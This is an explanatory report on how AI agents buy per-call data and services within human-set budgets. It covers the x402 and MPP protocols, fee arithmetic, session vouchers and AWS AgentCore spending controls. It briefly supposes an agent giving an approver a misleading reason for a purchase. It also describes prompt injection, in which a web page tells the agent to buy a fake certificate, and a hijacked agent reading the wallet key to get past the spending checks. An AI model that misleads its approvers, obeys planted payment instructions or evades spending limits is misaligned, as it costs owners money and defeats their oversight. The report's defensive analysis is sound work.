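# How AI agents buy small, per-call digital services within human-set budgets

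## What it means for an agent to buy services while it works

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to finish a task. Some agents can now spend money while they work. When a task needs a web search, a company filing or a share price, the agent can pay a seller a few cents or less for that one request, without a person approving the purchase. A paid call is a single request of this kind to a digital service, priced and paid for separately. The owner, the person or organisation whose money the agent spends, sets limits beforehand and may look at the spending only afterwards.

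In a hypothetical task, an analyst asks an agent for a short report on a manufacturer's finances and allows it $0.50 for outside information. Web searches cost $0.01 each, company filings $0.02, market-data queries $0.05, and a premium dataset on the company's suppliers and customers $0.30. The analyst then turns to other work, and the agent decides what to buy without supervision. Whether the $0.50 buys anything useful depends on a series of these small decisions.

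### How a purchase fits into the work

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding program carries out, and the program returns the result to the model as text. Many tools are APIs (application programming interfaces), through which one program requests data or work from another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies meet, defines agents in similar terms and gives the "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Claude as a familiar example. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard through which agents find and call outside tools, so developers don't have to build a separate connection for each one.

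In the example, the agent runs a few searches and finds that it lacks the company's latest debt figures. It searches a catalogue of paid services and finds two sellers of filings. Each seller sends a quote with its price and payment terms before providing anything. One asks $0.02 and the other $0.03 for what appears to be the same document. The agent pays the cheaper seller, checks that the filing covers the right company and year, and adds the figures to its draft. Two open protocols standardise this exchange: x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase published in 2025, and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which the payment processor Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo released in March 2026.

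After four searches, three filings and two market-data queries, the agent has spent $0.20 of its $0.50 cap. The remaining $0.30 is exactly the price of the premium dataset. Buying it would leave no money to replace a faulty delivery, and the filings may already answer the analyst's question. A cap can prevent overspending, but the agent still has to judge whether the next purchase is worth making and when to stop.

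Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 AI models tasks of about this size, with real payments. One task was to calculate the combined market value of two companies. All 12 models bought the same two price quotes and two filing sheets, spent $0.030 and passed. On another task, the models had to find a cryptocurrency investment pool that met set requirements for yield and size. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each bought three web searches and used up the $0.030 budget. Sol scored 100 out of 100, while Luna reported that no pool qualified and scored zero. The amount spent, in other words, reveals little about what the owner got for it. (The researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway through which the models ran.)

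Any agent can make some simple checks. Chen and colleagues describe how, before paying, an agent can compare the quote with the seller's listed price, see whether the quote has expired and search its own purchase history for the same item. Afterwards it can compare the delivery with the request. In their test, the agents decided which of these checks to perform. Guillaume Poncin, chief technology officer of the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, argued for something similar in Stripe's 2026 conference session *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*. He said agents need a step where they check whether they did what the person asked.

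The agent pays from a wallet, an account together with the signing key that authorises payments from it. Wallets for paid calls mostly hold stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, such as USDC for the US dollar. Allen and colleagues caution that although a wallet lets an agent pay without an approval step, the operator can still shut the agent down, and conventional payment systems can offer the same automation without a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain).

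Giving an agent a wallet makes prompt injection, a known weakness, more expensive. The model reads search results, sellers' descriptions and purchased documents as text, alongside its owner's instructions. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in this material so that the agent will follow it as an instruction. A supplier's web page might include an instruction to buy a "verification certificate" for $0.25, and that payment would be well within the analyst's budget.

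### Why ordinary billing fits badly

Most paid services online assume that a person will sign up. x402's promotional flyer, *Seamless AI Payments, One Line of Code*, lists five things a person usually has to do to use an API: create an account, add a payment method, buy credits or a subscription, manage an API key (a secret code that identifies the customer) and make the payment. Stripe's guide for developers, *Machine payments*, likewise says that these steps require human input and prevent agents from finishing tasks on their own. Both organisations are promoting an alternative, but the difficulty is real, because the analyst cannot open accounts in advance with sellers that the agent will discover only halfway through the report.

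Card fees are a separate problem. The standard rate in Stripe's *Pricing built for any business model* starts at 2.9 percent plus $0.30 per successful card charge. For a one-cent search, the fee is

0.029 × $0.01 + $0.30 = $0.30029,

or about 30 times the price of the search. A seller bearing that fee would lose 29 cents on every sale. Fee and price are equal at about $0.31, and the fee drops below 5 percent of the price only when the purchase exceeds about $14. For US dollars, the minimum charge in Stripe's *Supported currencies* is $0.50, a floor meant to keep the fee from exceeding the charge. The analyst's whole budget is therefore the smallest card payment that Stripe will process. Even without that floor, nine separate card charges for the first $0.20 of information would incur about $2.71 in fees.

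Card fees pay partly for fraud protection. O'Grady and Policharla (2026) argue in *Bajillion* that this protection is of little use for tiny payments, because resolving a dispute costs far more than the payment itself and a cheated buyer does better to avoid that seller in future. They accept that a card may be the better choice for travel or groceries.

Stablecoins avoid the fixed card fee, but not every cost. The x402 flyer advertises near-zero fees and payments below one cent. But O'Grady and Policharla, who propose a system for combining many small payments before recording them, point out that the computers in a blockchain network must receive, check and store every transaction. For payments of around a tenth of a cent, the resulting fee can match or exceed the payment. Stripe sets a minimum of 0.01 USDC for a stablecoin payment, which the one-cent search just meets. Sellers who charge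 less per call have to let the charges accumulate to that minimum.

Prepaid accounts are still better for sellers that the agent uses often. A $10 card top-up costs $0.59 in fees, or about 0.06 cents per search over a thousand one-cent searches. Poncin said that Alchemy's customers get thousands of API calls for $1, a pattern that most of the new protocols support poorly. With a subscription, the owner also knows the bill in advance. The computer scientist Nick Szabo pointed out in *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* (1999) that a flat fee limits how much a customer can lose when someone else does the buying. A phone card, which has a price per unit and a fixed ceiling, offers some of the same safety. Per-call payment makes the most sense for occasional or unpredictable needs, since holding $10 with each of ten sellers would tie up $100 just to buy a 50-cent report.

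### Why earlier micropayments failed

The idea of charging a few cents for a web page is old. HTTP, the rules by which browsers and servers communicate, has long included a status code, 402, for "Payment Required". In the 1990s, Digital Equipment's MilliCent system let people buy electronic scrip from brokers in larger sums and spend it in tiny amounts. Neither led to widespread micropayments, and the web came to rely on advertising instead.

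Szabo thought that engineers were working on the wrong problem. Even if the payment technology were free, he argued, the buyer's mental effort would keep prices from becoming very small. People are unsure of their future income and needs, struggle to judge a product before buying it, and cannot weigh every alternative. Comparing many cheap items can therefore take more effort than the items are worth. The writer Clay Shirky similarly argued, in a passage reproduced by Technology Liberation Front (2006), that the anxiety of buying comes "from the very act of deciding", however small the price. Cryptocurrencies later made it cheaper to move money, yet micropayments still did not catch on, and Allen and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was human decision-making.

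An agent might remove much of that friction. The analyst decides once that the report may cost up to $0.50, and software checks every purchase against that limit. A spending limit like this for one piece of work, usually with an expiry time, is called a session budget. The research firm Forrester makes the boldest version of this argument in *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments*. It attributes thirty years of micropayment failure to the human payer alone and asserts that agents have no mental transaction cost.

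Deciding on a one-cent purchase causes an agent no anxiety, but it still costs money because the model has to run. In the research tasks that Chen and colleagues set, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data, while the model's own computation cost $2.2028. GPT-6 Luna averaged $0.0107 for data and $0.0150 for computation. These computing costs cover all of the model's work on a question, so they overstate the cost of deciding what to buy. They can still far exceed the data budget, and a $0.50 cap on purchases doesn't limit them.

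Szabo also considered "intelligent agents" as a remedy but doubted that they would work. Customers would find it hard to tell whether an agent served them or the seller, and checking might take as much effort as reading every line of the bill. They would also struggle to convey their preferences, since people often do not know what they want until they see it. Language models have made preferences easier to convey, because an owner can now give instructions in ordinary sentences, but the problem of checking remains. Szabo warned that summary bills make it easy to hide small false charges, and an analyst who sees only "$0.41 spent on data" will not notice that the agent paid twice for a two-cent filing. With a standing rule, the owner does not have to decide on each purchase, but someone still has to write a sensible rule and check whether the agent spent well within it.

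### How this differs from shopping at a checkout

Agents can also shop for goods on a person's behalf, which is easy to confuse with buying services for their own work. Shopping involves a cart, a delivery address, sales tax and usually a person who wants the item and can authorise the purchase. In Stripe's 2026 session, Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski said he knew of no agent that needed a T-shirt. He said agents need API calls, data and access to MCP servers for their own work. In his demonstration, the software requested weather data and was asked to pay one cent in USDC. It repeated the request with proof of payment and received the data.

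Someone who orders a shirt will notice if the wrong one arrives, but the analyst sees only the finished report, where a bad filing may have led to a plausible but false sentence. Recovering the money is also harder. In the payment systems covered by *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a study of fraud against agents that spend money, payments go out without a person's involvement and can't be reversed once the money has moved to the seller. Stripe gives sellers a refund function for machine payments, but a dishonest seller has little reason to use it.

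### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Protocol and product documents describe what an owner can forbid and which software enforces the ban. They can establish that a wallet with a 50-cent budget should refuse to spend more than that, but not how sensibly an agent will spend the 50 cents.

That requires controlled experiments, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, in which several models face the same sellers, prices and budget. These experiments show which mistakes agents make and when, but only under conditions the researchers choose. Security tests check whether an attacker can trigger an unwanted payment or obtain a service without paying. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often criminals use it.

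*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base over 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5.5 cents each on average. Payment records like these show the scale of spending through amounts and addresses, but not whether a language model chose the purchase or whether the buyer received anything useful. Reports of losses can show whether agents' spending has harmed anyone and who ended up paying, but they can't give a failure rate without a count of the purchases that went well.

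## What the payment protocols specify, step by step

Under both x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), an agent sends one request to get the seller's quote and a second with the payment attached. Both protocols can also combine many small payments to the same seller.

### A one-cent purchase through x402

Suppose the analyst's agent wants one web search for $0.01. In the order that Coinbase sets out for sellers, the purchase goes like this:

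1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the search, with no payment.
2. The seller's server answers with status code 402 and puts its quote in a header named PAYMENT-REQUIRED. (A header is a labelled line that accompanies a web request or response, separate from the main content.)
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to pay one cent, and the agent repeats the request with the authorisation in a PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header.
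4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a third party that checks signed payments and submits them for settlement. The facilitator reports whether this one is valid.
5. The server runs the search.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and one cent moves from the agent's wallet to the seller's.
7. The server returns the search results, with a receipt in a PAYMENT-RESPONSE header.

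These header names belong to version 2 of x402, released in December 2025. *402 Payment Required* (2026), an article from the Agentic AI Foundation (an industry body for open agent standards), points out that examples written for version 1 can mislead developers. For instance, version 2 calls the price field "amount" instead of "maxAmountRequired".

The quote lists one or more ways to pay, each with a price, a token, a blockchain, the seller's wallet address and a time limit. Prices are in the token's smallest unit. In the example in x402's core specification, the price is "10000", which equals $0.01 because one USDC contains a million units. An agent's software has to make this conversion before it can compare a quote with a budget in dollars.

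### What the signature covers

For a USDC payment on Base and similar blockchains, the wallet signs six fields. The example in the specification has these values:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| from | the agent's wallet address | who pays |
| to | the seller's wallet address | who receives the money |
| value | 10000 | the amount, here $0.01 |
| validAfter | 1740672089 | the earliest time the payment can go through |
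| validBefore | 1740672154 | the expiry, here 65 seconds later |
| nonce | a random 32-byte number | a one-time number that prevents reuse |

The signature also ties the payment to one token on one blockchain. Changing the amount or the payee invalidates the signature. The token's program on the blockchain records each one-time number and rejects any reuse, so a seller cannot collect twice on the same authorisation.

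The signed fields don't include the search itself. The seller's web address is in the same header as the payment but outside the signature, and the search terms are in the request. The signature therefore proves that the wallet agreed to pay one cent to a particular address within a particular minute, but not what the payment was for.

The one-time number also doesn't stop the agent from paying for the same thing twice. If the connection drops after settlement, the agent has paid but has no results. If it then signs a new authorisation, that creates a new number and a second valid payment. Base's developer guide advises a client whose payment has timed out to retry "with same or higher payment", which is risky if the agent hasn't checked whether the first payment went through. Resending the same signed authorisation is safer because the blockchain will process it only once, although the seller's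 software may not recognise the repeat and so may not deliver the results.

### Why checking and settling are separate

A facilitator offers two operations, "verify" and "settle". To verify a payment, it checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount and the time window, compares the payment with the seller's quote, and simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. No money moves at this stage. The specification requires that the payment "meets or exceeds" the price, which doesn't clearly rule out an overpayment. The version for the Solana blockchain requires the exact amount.

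Separating the check from settlement lets the seller do the work in between. The check keeps the server from running a search for an agent with an empty wallet. If the search engine is down, the server can skip settlement and let the authorisation expire, so the agent pays nothing. Settling last also helps when the price depends on how much work the request takes, because the seller can't know the final charge until the work is done.

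A payment can pass the check and still fail to settle, because the check only describes the wallet at one moment. An agent with $0.01 left could sign one-cent authorisations for two sellers at about the same time. Both might pass the check, but only one could settle. In Coinbase's order, the unpaid seller has wasted a search but can still withhold the results. A seller that delivers straight after the check responds faster but risks handing over the results without being paid.

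The facilitator has limited power over the money. *Scheme: exact on EVM*, the x402 document for fixed-price payments on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, specifies that the facilitator pays the network fee and submits the transfer but cannot change the amount or the destination. According to *x402*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the facilitator never holds the funds, and sellers who connect to the blockchain themselves don't need one. A seller that uses a facilitator still has to trust its answers, since a false report of settlement would lead the seller to provide the service without being paid.

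Coinbase runs a facilitator as a commercial service. It screens payments for sanctioned and high-risk addresses, and may decline a payment even if the signature is valid. According to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*, checks are free, and so are a seller's first 1,000 blockchain transactions each month. Each further transaction costs $0.001. For a one-cent search, that is far less than a card fee but still 10 percent of the price.

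### Fixed prices and price ceilings

x402 calls its ways of charging "schemes". Under the "exact" scheme, the buyer authorises the advertised price and pays that amount. If a market-data query costs $0.05, the agent signs for 50,000 units and the seller receives 50,000 units, however much computing the query required. This suits searches, filings and anything else with a known price.

A fixed price fits less well when the agent pays another AI model to summarise a long filing, because the cost depends on how much text the model reads and writes. The "upto" scheme suits such purchases. As x402's *Payment Schemes* defines it, the buyer authorises a maximum for a single request and the seller charges for actual use. In Base's example, the buyer authorises up to $0.10 and the work comes to $0.04, so the seller collects $0.04 and the remaining $0.06 stays in the buyer's wallet.

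An agent with a budget has to plan for the maximum charge it authorises rather than the likely charge. If the analyst's agent sends five such requests at once, it may expect to pay 5 × $0.04 = $0.20, but it has authorised 5 × $0.10 = $0.50, the whole budget. It can safely treat the other $0.30 as available only after the charges settle.

"Upto" also requires more trust in the seller. The signature prevents a charge above $0.10, but the seller measures the use, so a charge of $0.09 for $0.04 of work would still be valid. Sellers decide what happens when a job fails halfway. Base advises them to set rules for failures, timeouts and partial work before launch, but the signed ceiling doesn't include those rules.

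Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme* specifies that "upto" payments go through Permit2, a shared blockchain program that uses signed permits to move tokens. A wallet must first give Permit2 standing permission to move its tokens. An "exact" payment in USDC doesn't need this permission, because USDC can process signed transfers directly.

### How MPP differs

MPP has the same basic exchange but builds it on HTTP's existing system for logging in. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey et al., 2026) defines the messages. It is an unfinished draft, written by staff at Tempo and Stripe for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The seller sends its quote, or "challenge", in the WWW-Authenticate header that servers normally use to ask for a password. The agent replies in the Authorization header, and the seller returns a Payment-Receipt.

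The quote specifies a payment method and what the draft calls an "intent", such as a single charge or a continuing session. A seller can offer several combinations, and an agent can state in advance which ones it prefers. The draft does not prescribe how money moves. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* lists stablecoins, cards through Stripe, and Bitcoin's Lightning network among the supported methods, and says that software written for MPP can also buy from existing x402 sellers.

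MPP ties a payment more closely to the request. Every quote has an identifier, which the server must link to the price details and any expiry time. For a request with content, such as a question to a model, the server should also include a digest, a short fingerprint of that content. If the agent sends its payment with a different question, the digests won't match and the server must reject it. This mainly protects the seller, who might otherwise get paid for a small job and have to do a large one. The link doesn't cover the seller's written description, and the draft warns against relying on that description to verify a payment.

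Stripe's guide for sellers, *MPP*, lists the company's usual minimums of $0.50 for card payments and 0.01 USDC for stablecoin payments. Card payments use shared payment tokens, which an agent can present in place of the owner's card details. At $0.001 per call, the card minimum covers 500 calls and the stablecoin minimum covers 10. Stripe sets these minimums, and the MPP protocol itself allows much smaller amounts.

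### Sessions

A session lets an agent make very small payments without a blockchain transaction for each one. The agent first deposits money in a payment channel, which holds it on the blockchain for one buyer and one seller. The agent then signs a voucher with each request, a message stating the total the seller may claim from the deposit. Tempo's *MPP Sessions* compares this to a petrol pump that reserves an amount on a card and charges the final sum when the driver has finished.

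The vouchers are cumulative. At $0.001 per call, the agent's first voucher is for $0.001, the next for $0.002, and the hundredth for $0.100. Each one replaces the last, so the seller only needs to keep the most recent. To check a voucher, the seller verifies a signature, which takes microseconds and involves no blockchain. At the end, the seller submits the latest voucher and collects what it has earned, and the rest of the deposit returns to the agent's wallet.

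This limits the agent's loss when a seller stops delivering. If the hundredth call returns no data, the agent can refuse to sign again and lose only the $0.001 it added for that call. The agent can lose more when a voucher authorises payment for more than the agent has used, which MPP's developer guide, *Sessions*, allows. The standard server software claims no more than the recorded use, but the seller keeps that record, and the channel itself only prevents claims above the amount the agent signed for.

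A session takes at least two blockchain transactions, one to open it and one to close it. Tempo describes the total as exactly two, but a session needs more if the seller collects earnings before it closes or the agent runs low and adds to its deposit. Sellers can collect on a schedule, and the example settings in the developer guide allow this every 60 seconds. Channels don't expire, so if an agent fails to close one, the owner's unspent money stays locked up. The agent can request closure on the blockchain without the seller's help and withdraw the deposit after 900 seconds, unless the seller claims its share first.

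The guide's maximum deposit setting applies to each channel separately, so it does not limit total spending on the task. Sessions began as a feature of Tempo's blockchain, but MPP now defines them as a general payment type that other networks can support.

### A thousand calls at a tenth of a cent

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls to one seller at $0.001 each. The buyer owes $1.00 under either protocol, but the cost of collecting it varies widely.

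With x402's "exact" scheme, the agent signs 1,000 separate authorisations and the facilitator settles each on the blockchain. If the seller has already used up its free transactions for the month, Coinbase's fee is

1,000 × $0.001 = $1.00,

which is everything the seller earned. If none of the free allowance is gone, the fee is zero, so a small seller might not notice the problem until its business grows.

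With an MPP session, the agent deposits $1.00 and signs 1,000 vouchers, the last for the full dollar. If the seller waits until the end to collect, two transactions reach the blockchain. The developer guide puts Tempo's fees below one cent per transaction, so the two together cost less than $0.02. If the agent stops after 640 calls, its last voucher is for $0.64 and it gets $0.36 back.

x402 now has a similar arrangement, so a fair comparison includes it too. Its *Batch Settlement* describes how the buyer makes a deposit and signs cumulative vouchers. The seller claims the money in one transaction and moves it to its own wallet in another. With one deposit, that makes three transactions, which cost $0.003 in total at Coinbase's rate.

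| | x402 "exact" | x402 "batch-settlement" | MPP session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit before the first call | none | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Payments the agent signs during the calls | 1,000 of $0.001 each | 1,000 cumulative vouchers | 1,000 cumulative vouchers |
| Blockchain transactions | 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Cost of those transactions | $1.00 | $0.003 | under $0.02 |

The middle column assumes that the agent deposits the whole dollar at the start. By default, x402's software deposits only five times the price of a call, which is half a cent here. The agent would need 200 deposits to cover 1,000 calls, and these alone would cost $0.20 at Coinbase's rate. A larger deposit lowers the fees but locks up more money with one seller.

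At Coinbase's rate, the three-transaction version is cheaper than "exact" from the fourth call to the same seller. As with prepaid accounts, a deposit makes sense with a seller the agent calls hundreds of times, but hardly for the analyst's nine purchases from several sellers. A card could also pay for the thousand calls if the seller added them up and charged once, but Stripe's standard fee on the $1.00 total would be about $0.33.

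### L402, the Lightning version

An older protocol, L402, also uses status code 402. Lightning Labs, a company that develops software for Bitcoin, introduced it in 2020 under the name LSAT. It relies on the Lightning network, which passes small bitcoin payments through channels between users without recording each payment on the Bitcoin blockchain. The seller's 402 response contains an invoice and an access token. The agent pays the invoice and receives a secret number as proof of payment, then repeats the request with the token and the number. The server can check with a short calculation that the number matches the invoice, so it needs no facilitator. The seller can let the agent reuse the token for later requests, whereas an x402 "exact" authorisation works only once. However, the agent needs a wallet that holds bitcoin, and it must pay before the seller does any work.

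### Paying for a tool through MCP

Agents can also pay for tools they call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). x402's *MCP Transport v2* gives the example of a tool called "financial_analysis", which costs one cent. The agent requests a deep analysis of Apple's shares. The server replies that payment is required and attaches the same kind of quote as before. The program around the model signs the payment and repeats the call with the same arguments, adding the authorisation in a metadata field. The server then returns the analysis as text, with the settlement details in another metadata field.

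Coinbase explains that in the current version, the quote arrives as a tool result marked as an error. The web request still succeeds with status code 200, so a monitoring system that looks only for code 402 would miss the quote. The quote also appears as plain text for programs that can't read the structured version, so the model may read the seller's wording directly. MPP's *MCP and JSON-RPC transport* uses error code −32042 for the quote and likewise puts the payment and receipt in metadata.

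The model receives a paid result in much the same form as a free one. It gets the text of the analysis and continues its task, while the surrounding program can store the receipt separately. In x402's example, the text begins "Strong fundamentals with positive outlook", and the receipt confirms that the payment succeeded. The agent still has to decide whether to include such a general statement in the report.

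### What record to keep

An owner who wants to review the spending later needs to connect each payment to a piece of work. For the two-cent company filing in the analyst's report, a useful record has four parts:

| Part | What to keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | seller, item, price, payee and expiry, plus any rival offers | filing for $0.02; another seller asked $0.03 |
| Payment | signed authorisation, one-time number, and receipt or error | $0.02 paid, with the blockchain transaction's identifier |
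| Delivery | the file or a fingerprint of it, the time, and the result of any checks | right company, right year |
| Use | where the result went, or why the agent discarded it | debt figure in the report's second paragraph |

The protocols supply only some of this. An x402 receipt must include whether settlement succeeded, the network and the transaction, but it need not include the price or the name of the item. The basic MPP receipt contains a status, a payment method, a time and a reference. Without the original quote, the analyst could not tell from either receipt what the two cents bought. x402 also leaves it to developers to group payments by task, and its core specification excludes buyer-side budget management.

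In a session, the reference on a receipt identifies the whole channel instead of one purchase. The receipt also shows the running total, so software can work out the price of a call by subtracting the previous total. If the total rises from $0.417 to $0.418, the call cost $0.001.

Under the MPP draft, a server may accept a payment and still refuse access under its own policy, in which case it returns status code 403. Ryan and colleagues forbid servers to attach a receipt to an error response, so the buyer's only evidence that it paid and got nothing is the agent's own log and the wallet's history.

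A company can collect part of the record centrally by sending its agents' traffic through a gateway, a program that inspects requests as they pass. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a header. If the payment details are also in headers, the gateway can log the tool, the price and the reported settlement without reading the message body. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, the gateway must still check that the header matches the body, and a header alone doesn't prove payment.

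### What a specification cannot show

The protocols specify how the software should behave, but developers write their own versions, and some depart from the rules or fill gaps badly. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports 11 vulnerabilities found in an audit of three software kits and four live services. In one case, a Python kit granted access before the payment had settled. An owner therefore learns little about a seller from its support for x402 or MPP.

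Even if the software worked perfectly, a receipt wouldn't show whether the purchase was useful. A search that finds the manufacturer's missing debt figures and a search that finds nothing useful both cost one cent and produce a receipt marked "success".

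## What limits owners can set, and what those limits leave open

An owner who doesn't want to approve each payment has to set limits before the agent starts, because a receipt arrives too late to prevent a bad purchase. The analyst with the $0.50 budget could also cap the size of each payment, list the sellers the agent may use, or require approval for expensive purchases. How reliably these limits work depends mostly on which software enforces them.

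### Where a limit takes effect

An owner can write a limit, such as "Spend no more than $0.50," into the prompt, the instructions that the model reads. The model has to keep following the rule, add up its purchases correctly and ignore any instruction on a web page to spend more. If it fails at any of these, nothing stops the payment.

The program around the model can do the arithmetic instead. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) that compares each price with the session budget and rejects payments that are too large. The model's arithmetic errors can't break this limit. But Racioppi (2026) objects in *Mandato* that when the same application both decides and acts, a bug or a successful prompt injection can get around the check. For example, an agent that can run commands and read the wallet's signing key from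 a file could pay without going through the middleware.

Keeping the key away from the agent closes that route. If a wallet provider or payment service controls signing, the agent can only request a signature, and the service can refuse. A limit enforced this way is a hard limit, meaning that software outside the model refuses payments that exceed it.

A contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, can also enforce a hard limit. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, describes two common forms. With a token allowance, the owner lets a particular address move up to a set amount. A programmable wallet checks each transaction against the owner's rules before accepting it, and those rules can include rate limits and running totals. But a blockchain transaction, like an x402 signature, doesn't include what the payment is for, so the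 contract can't distinguish a useful purchase from a useless one at the same price.

### Seven controls

| Control | In the analyst's task | Where software can enforce it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | nothing over $0.10 | agent code, wallet, payment service or contract | the agent makes many small bad purchases |
| Session budget | $0.50 in total | agent code, wallet, payment service or contract | the agent spends all of it on the wrong things |
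| Expiry | no payments after one hour | agent code, wallet, payment service or contract | the agent leaves a necessary purchase too late |
| Approved sellers | three named data companies | agent code, wallet, payment service or contract | the agent picks the wrong item from an approved seller |
| Permitted categories | filings and market data only | agent code or a policy check on each tool call | a seller mislabels an item |
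| Approval threshold | a person approves anything over $0.25 | agent code, wallet or payment service | the agent gives the person a misleading reason |
| Revocation | the analyst withdraws permission | wallet, payment service or contract | a payment the agent has already signed still goes through |

An owner could also put the first six limits in the prompt, where the model could get any of them wrong. Outside the model, amounts and times are the easiest to enforce because they are only numbers. A list of approved wallet addresses is nearly as simple, although one address may receive payment for hundreds of different items.

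Limits on categories of service are harder to enforce. Software can restrict an agent to a tool called "company_filings", but the seller chose that name and may deliver something else. If a language model classifies the service from its description instead, the limit again depends on a model's judgement.

Revoking an agent's permission affects only future payments. In the earlier x402 example, a signed authorisation stays valid for 65 seconds, and revocation doesn't by itself cancel it. The revocation also has to reach the software that approves payments. Racioppi's proposed system refuses requests when its list of revocations is older than a set limit, which is safer than relying on a list that may be out of date.

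### Hard limits and alerts

A hard limit blocks a payment, while an alert only notifies someone of it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, provides both in AgentCore payments, its service for agents that make paid calls. The service rejects any payment that would take a session past its cap, according to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. Developers can also set alarms on error rates or on how fast an agent is spending.

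Suppose a faulty agent buys the same two-cent filing ten times a second. It spends $12 a minute, so if someone takes 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, the loss is $180. A $0.50 cap stops the agent after 25 purchases, or two and a half seconds.

Alerts are still useful for problems that a cap allows. A hundred sessions might each stay within a $0.50 cap while all buying from the same worthless seller, and the owner would notice only by looking at their combined spending. AWS suggests a dashboard that includes each agent's total spending and why payments were refused. A sudden run of refusals could be an early sign that an agent is stuck in a loop or under attack.

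### Amazon's AgentCore payments in detail

AWS introduced the service as a preview in May 2026. It became generally available on 18 August, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), with support for MPP and for x402's "upto" payments. It works with wallets from Coinbase and from Stripe's wallet business, Privy. The parties are the owner, the developer who builds the agent, AWS and the wallet provider, and a purchase goes like this:

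1. The owner puts money into a wallet on the wallet provider's own site. Card details stay there, out of the agent's reach.
2. The owner separately gives the agent permission to spend from that wallet.
3. The developer's application opens a payment session with a maximum amount and an expiry time, for example $100 and 60 minutes.
4. The agent requests a paid service and receives a quote. It passes the quote to AWS together with the session's identifier.
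5. AWS checks the price against what remains of the session budget. If there is enough, it uses a short-lived token to ask the wallet provider for a signature.
6. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.

The agent never handles the wallet's key or the developer's passwords for the wallet provider, so a web page that tricks the agent into printing all the information it has would not reveal them. The owner can also revoke the permission or withdraw the money at any time, without the developer's help.

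AWS divides access to the service among four roles, or sets of permissions, so that no single role can both raise a budget and spend it. The role that configures sessions is explicitly barred from making payments. A hijacked agent can't raise its own budget unless the developer has given it both the role that sets budgets and the role that spends them.

A separate AWS product, Policy, controls which paid tools each agent may call and with what parameters. It works only if the developer routes the calls through an AWS gateway. With both Policy and a session budget in place, the analyst's agent might have permission to call a filings tool but not a trading tool, and the budget would limit what it spends on filings.

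Some of these protections depend on the developer's settings. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes the spending budget as optional, so a session can have an expiry time but no spending cap. AWS describes only two limits for a session, one on total spending and one on time, and neither prevents the agent from spending the whole budget on one purchase.

That matters because payment can be automatic. AWS's *Process a payment* describes a plugin for one agent framework that responds to a 402 quote by paying and repeating the request, unless the developer turns this off. A model may therefore commit its owner to a price just by trying to open a page. If the analyst's agent has $0.30 left and opens a page that costs $0.30, the plugin can spend the full amount before the model has evaluated whether the page is worth it. The plugin gives the model a tool for looking up the session's budget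 and expiry, but the lookup happens only if the model calls the tool.

AWS's *ProcessPayment* lets a developer attach an identifier to each payment request so that AWS can recognise a repeat and not treat it as a new purchase. The identifier is optional, and AWS's sample code creates a new random one each time it runs, so a program that reruns this code after a timeout could pay twice within the same budget. The only success status in the *ProcessPayment* reference is "PROOF_GENERATED", which confirms that a signature was generated, not that anything was delivered.

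*The size of the budget also matters.* In an example from AWS's *Technical deep dive* (2026), an agent has $10.00 to analyse Amazon's shares. It spends $2.50, buying financial data for $0.50, a supply-chain report for $1.20 and a benchmark dataset for $0.80. It could have wasted the other $7.50 without having a payment refused. AWS recommends starting with a small budget and raising it as the agent proves reliable.

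### When two payments arrive together

Agents often send several requests at once, which makes a budget harder to enforce than it looks. Suppose an agent has spent $0.90 of a $1.00 session budget, and two calls costing $0.08 each arrive at the same moment. A simple program checks each one against the recorded total:

$0.90 + $0.08 = $0.98.

Both calls pass, because neither payment is in the record when the other check takes place. The agent pays for both, and the total becomes

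$0.90 + 2 × $0.08 = $1.06.

The program added correctly each time but still overspent by six cents. With 20 simultaneous calls, the total could reach $0.90 + 20 × $0.08 = $2.50, two and a half times the budget.

To prevent this, the payment service has to set the money aside before it pays. It keeps track of reserved money as well as spent money, and approves a call only if the price is no more than

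available = budget − spent − reserved.

The check and the reservation must also be atomic, meaning that they happen as one step that no other request can interrupt. Here is the same example with reservations:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both calls arrive | $0.90 | $0.00 | $0.10 |
| The service reserves $0.08 for call A | $0.90 | $0.08 | $0.02 |
| The service refuses call B, which also needs $0.08 | $0.90 | $0.08 | $0.02 |
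| If A succeeds | $0.98 | $0.00 | $0.02 |
| If A fails | $0.90 | $0.00 | $0.10 |

AgentCore payments uses this method. According to AWS, the service deducts the requested amount atomically, processes the payment through the wallet provider, and then commits the deduction or restores the money. AWS says this prevents overspending even when thousands of agents share one budget, but does not report a test alongside this claim.

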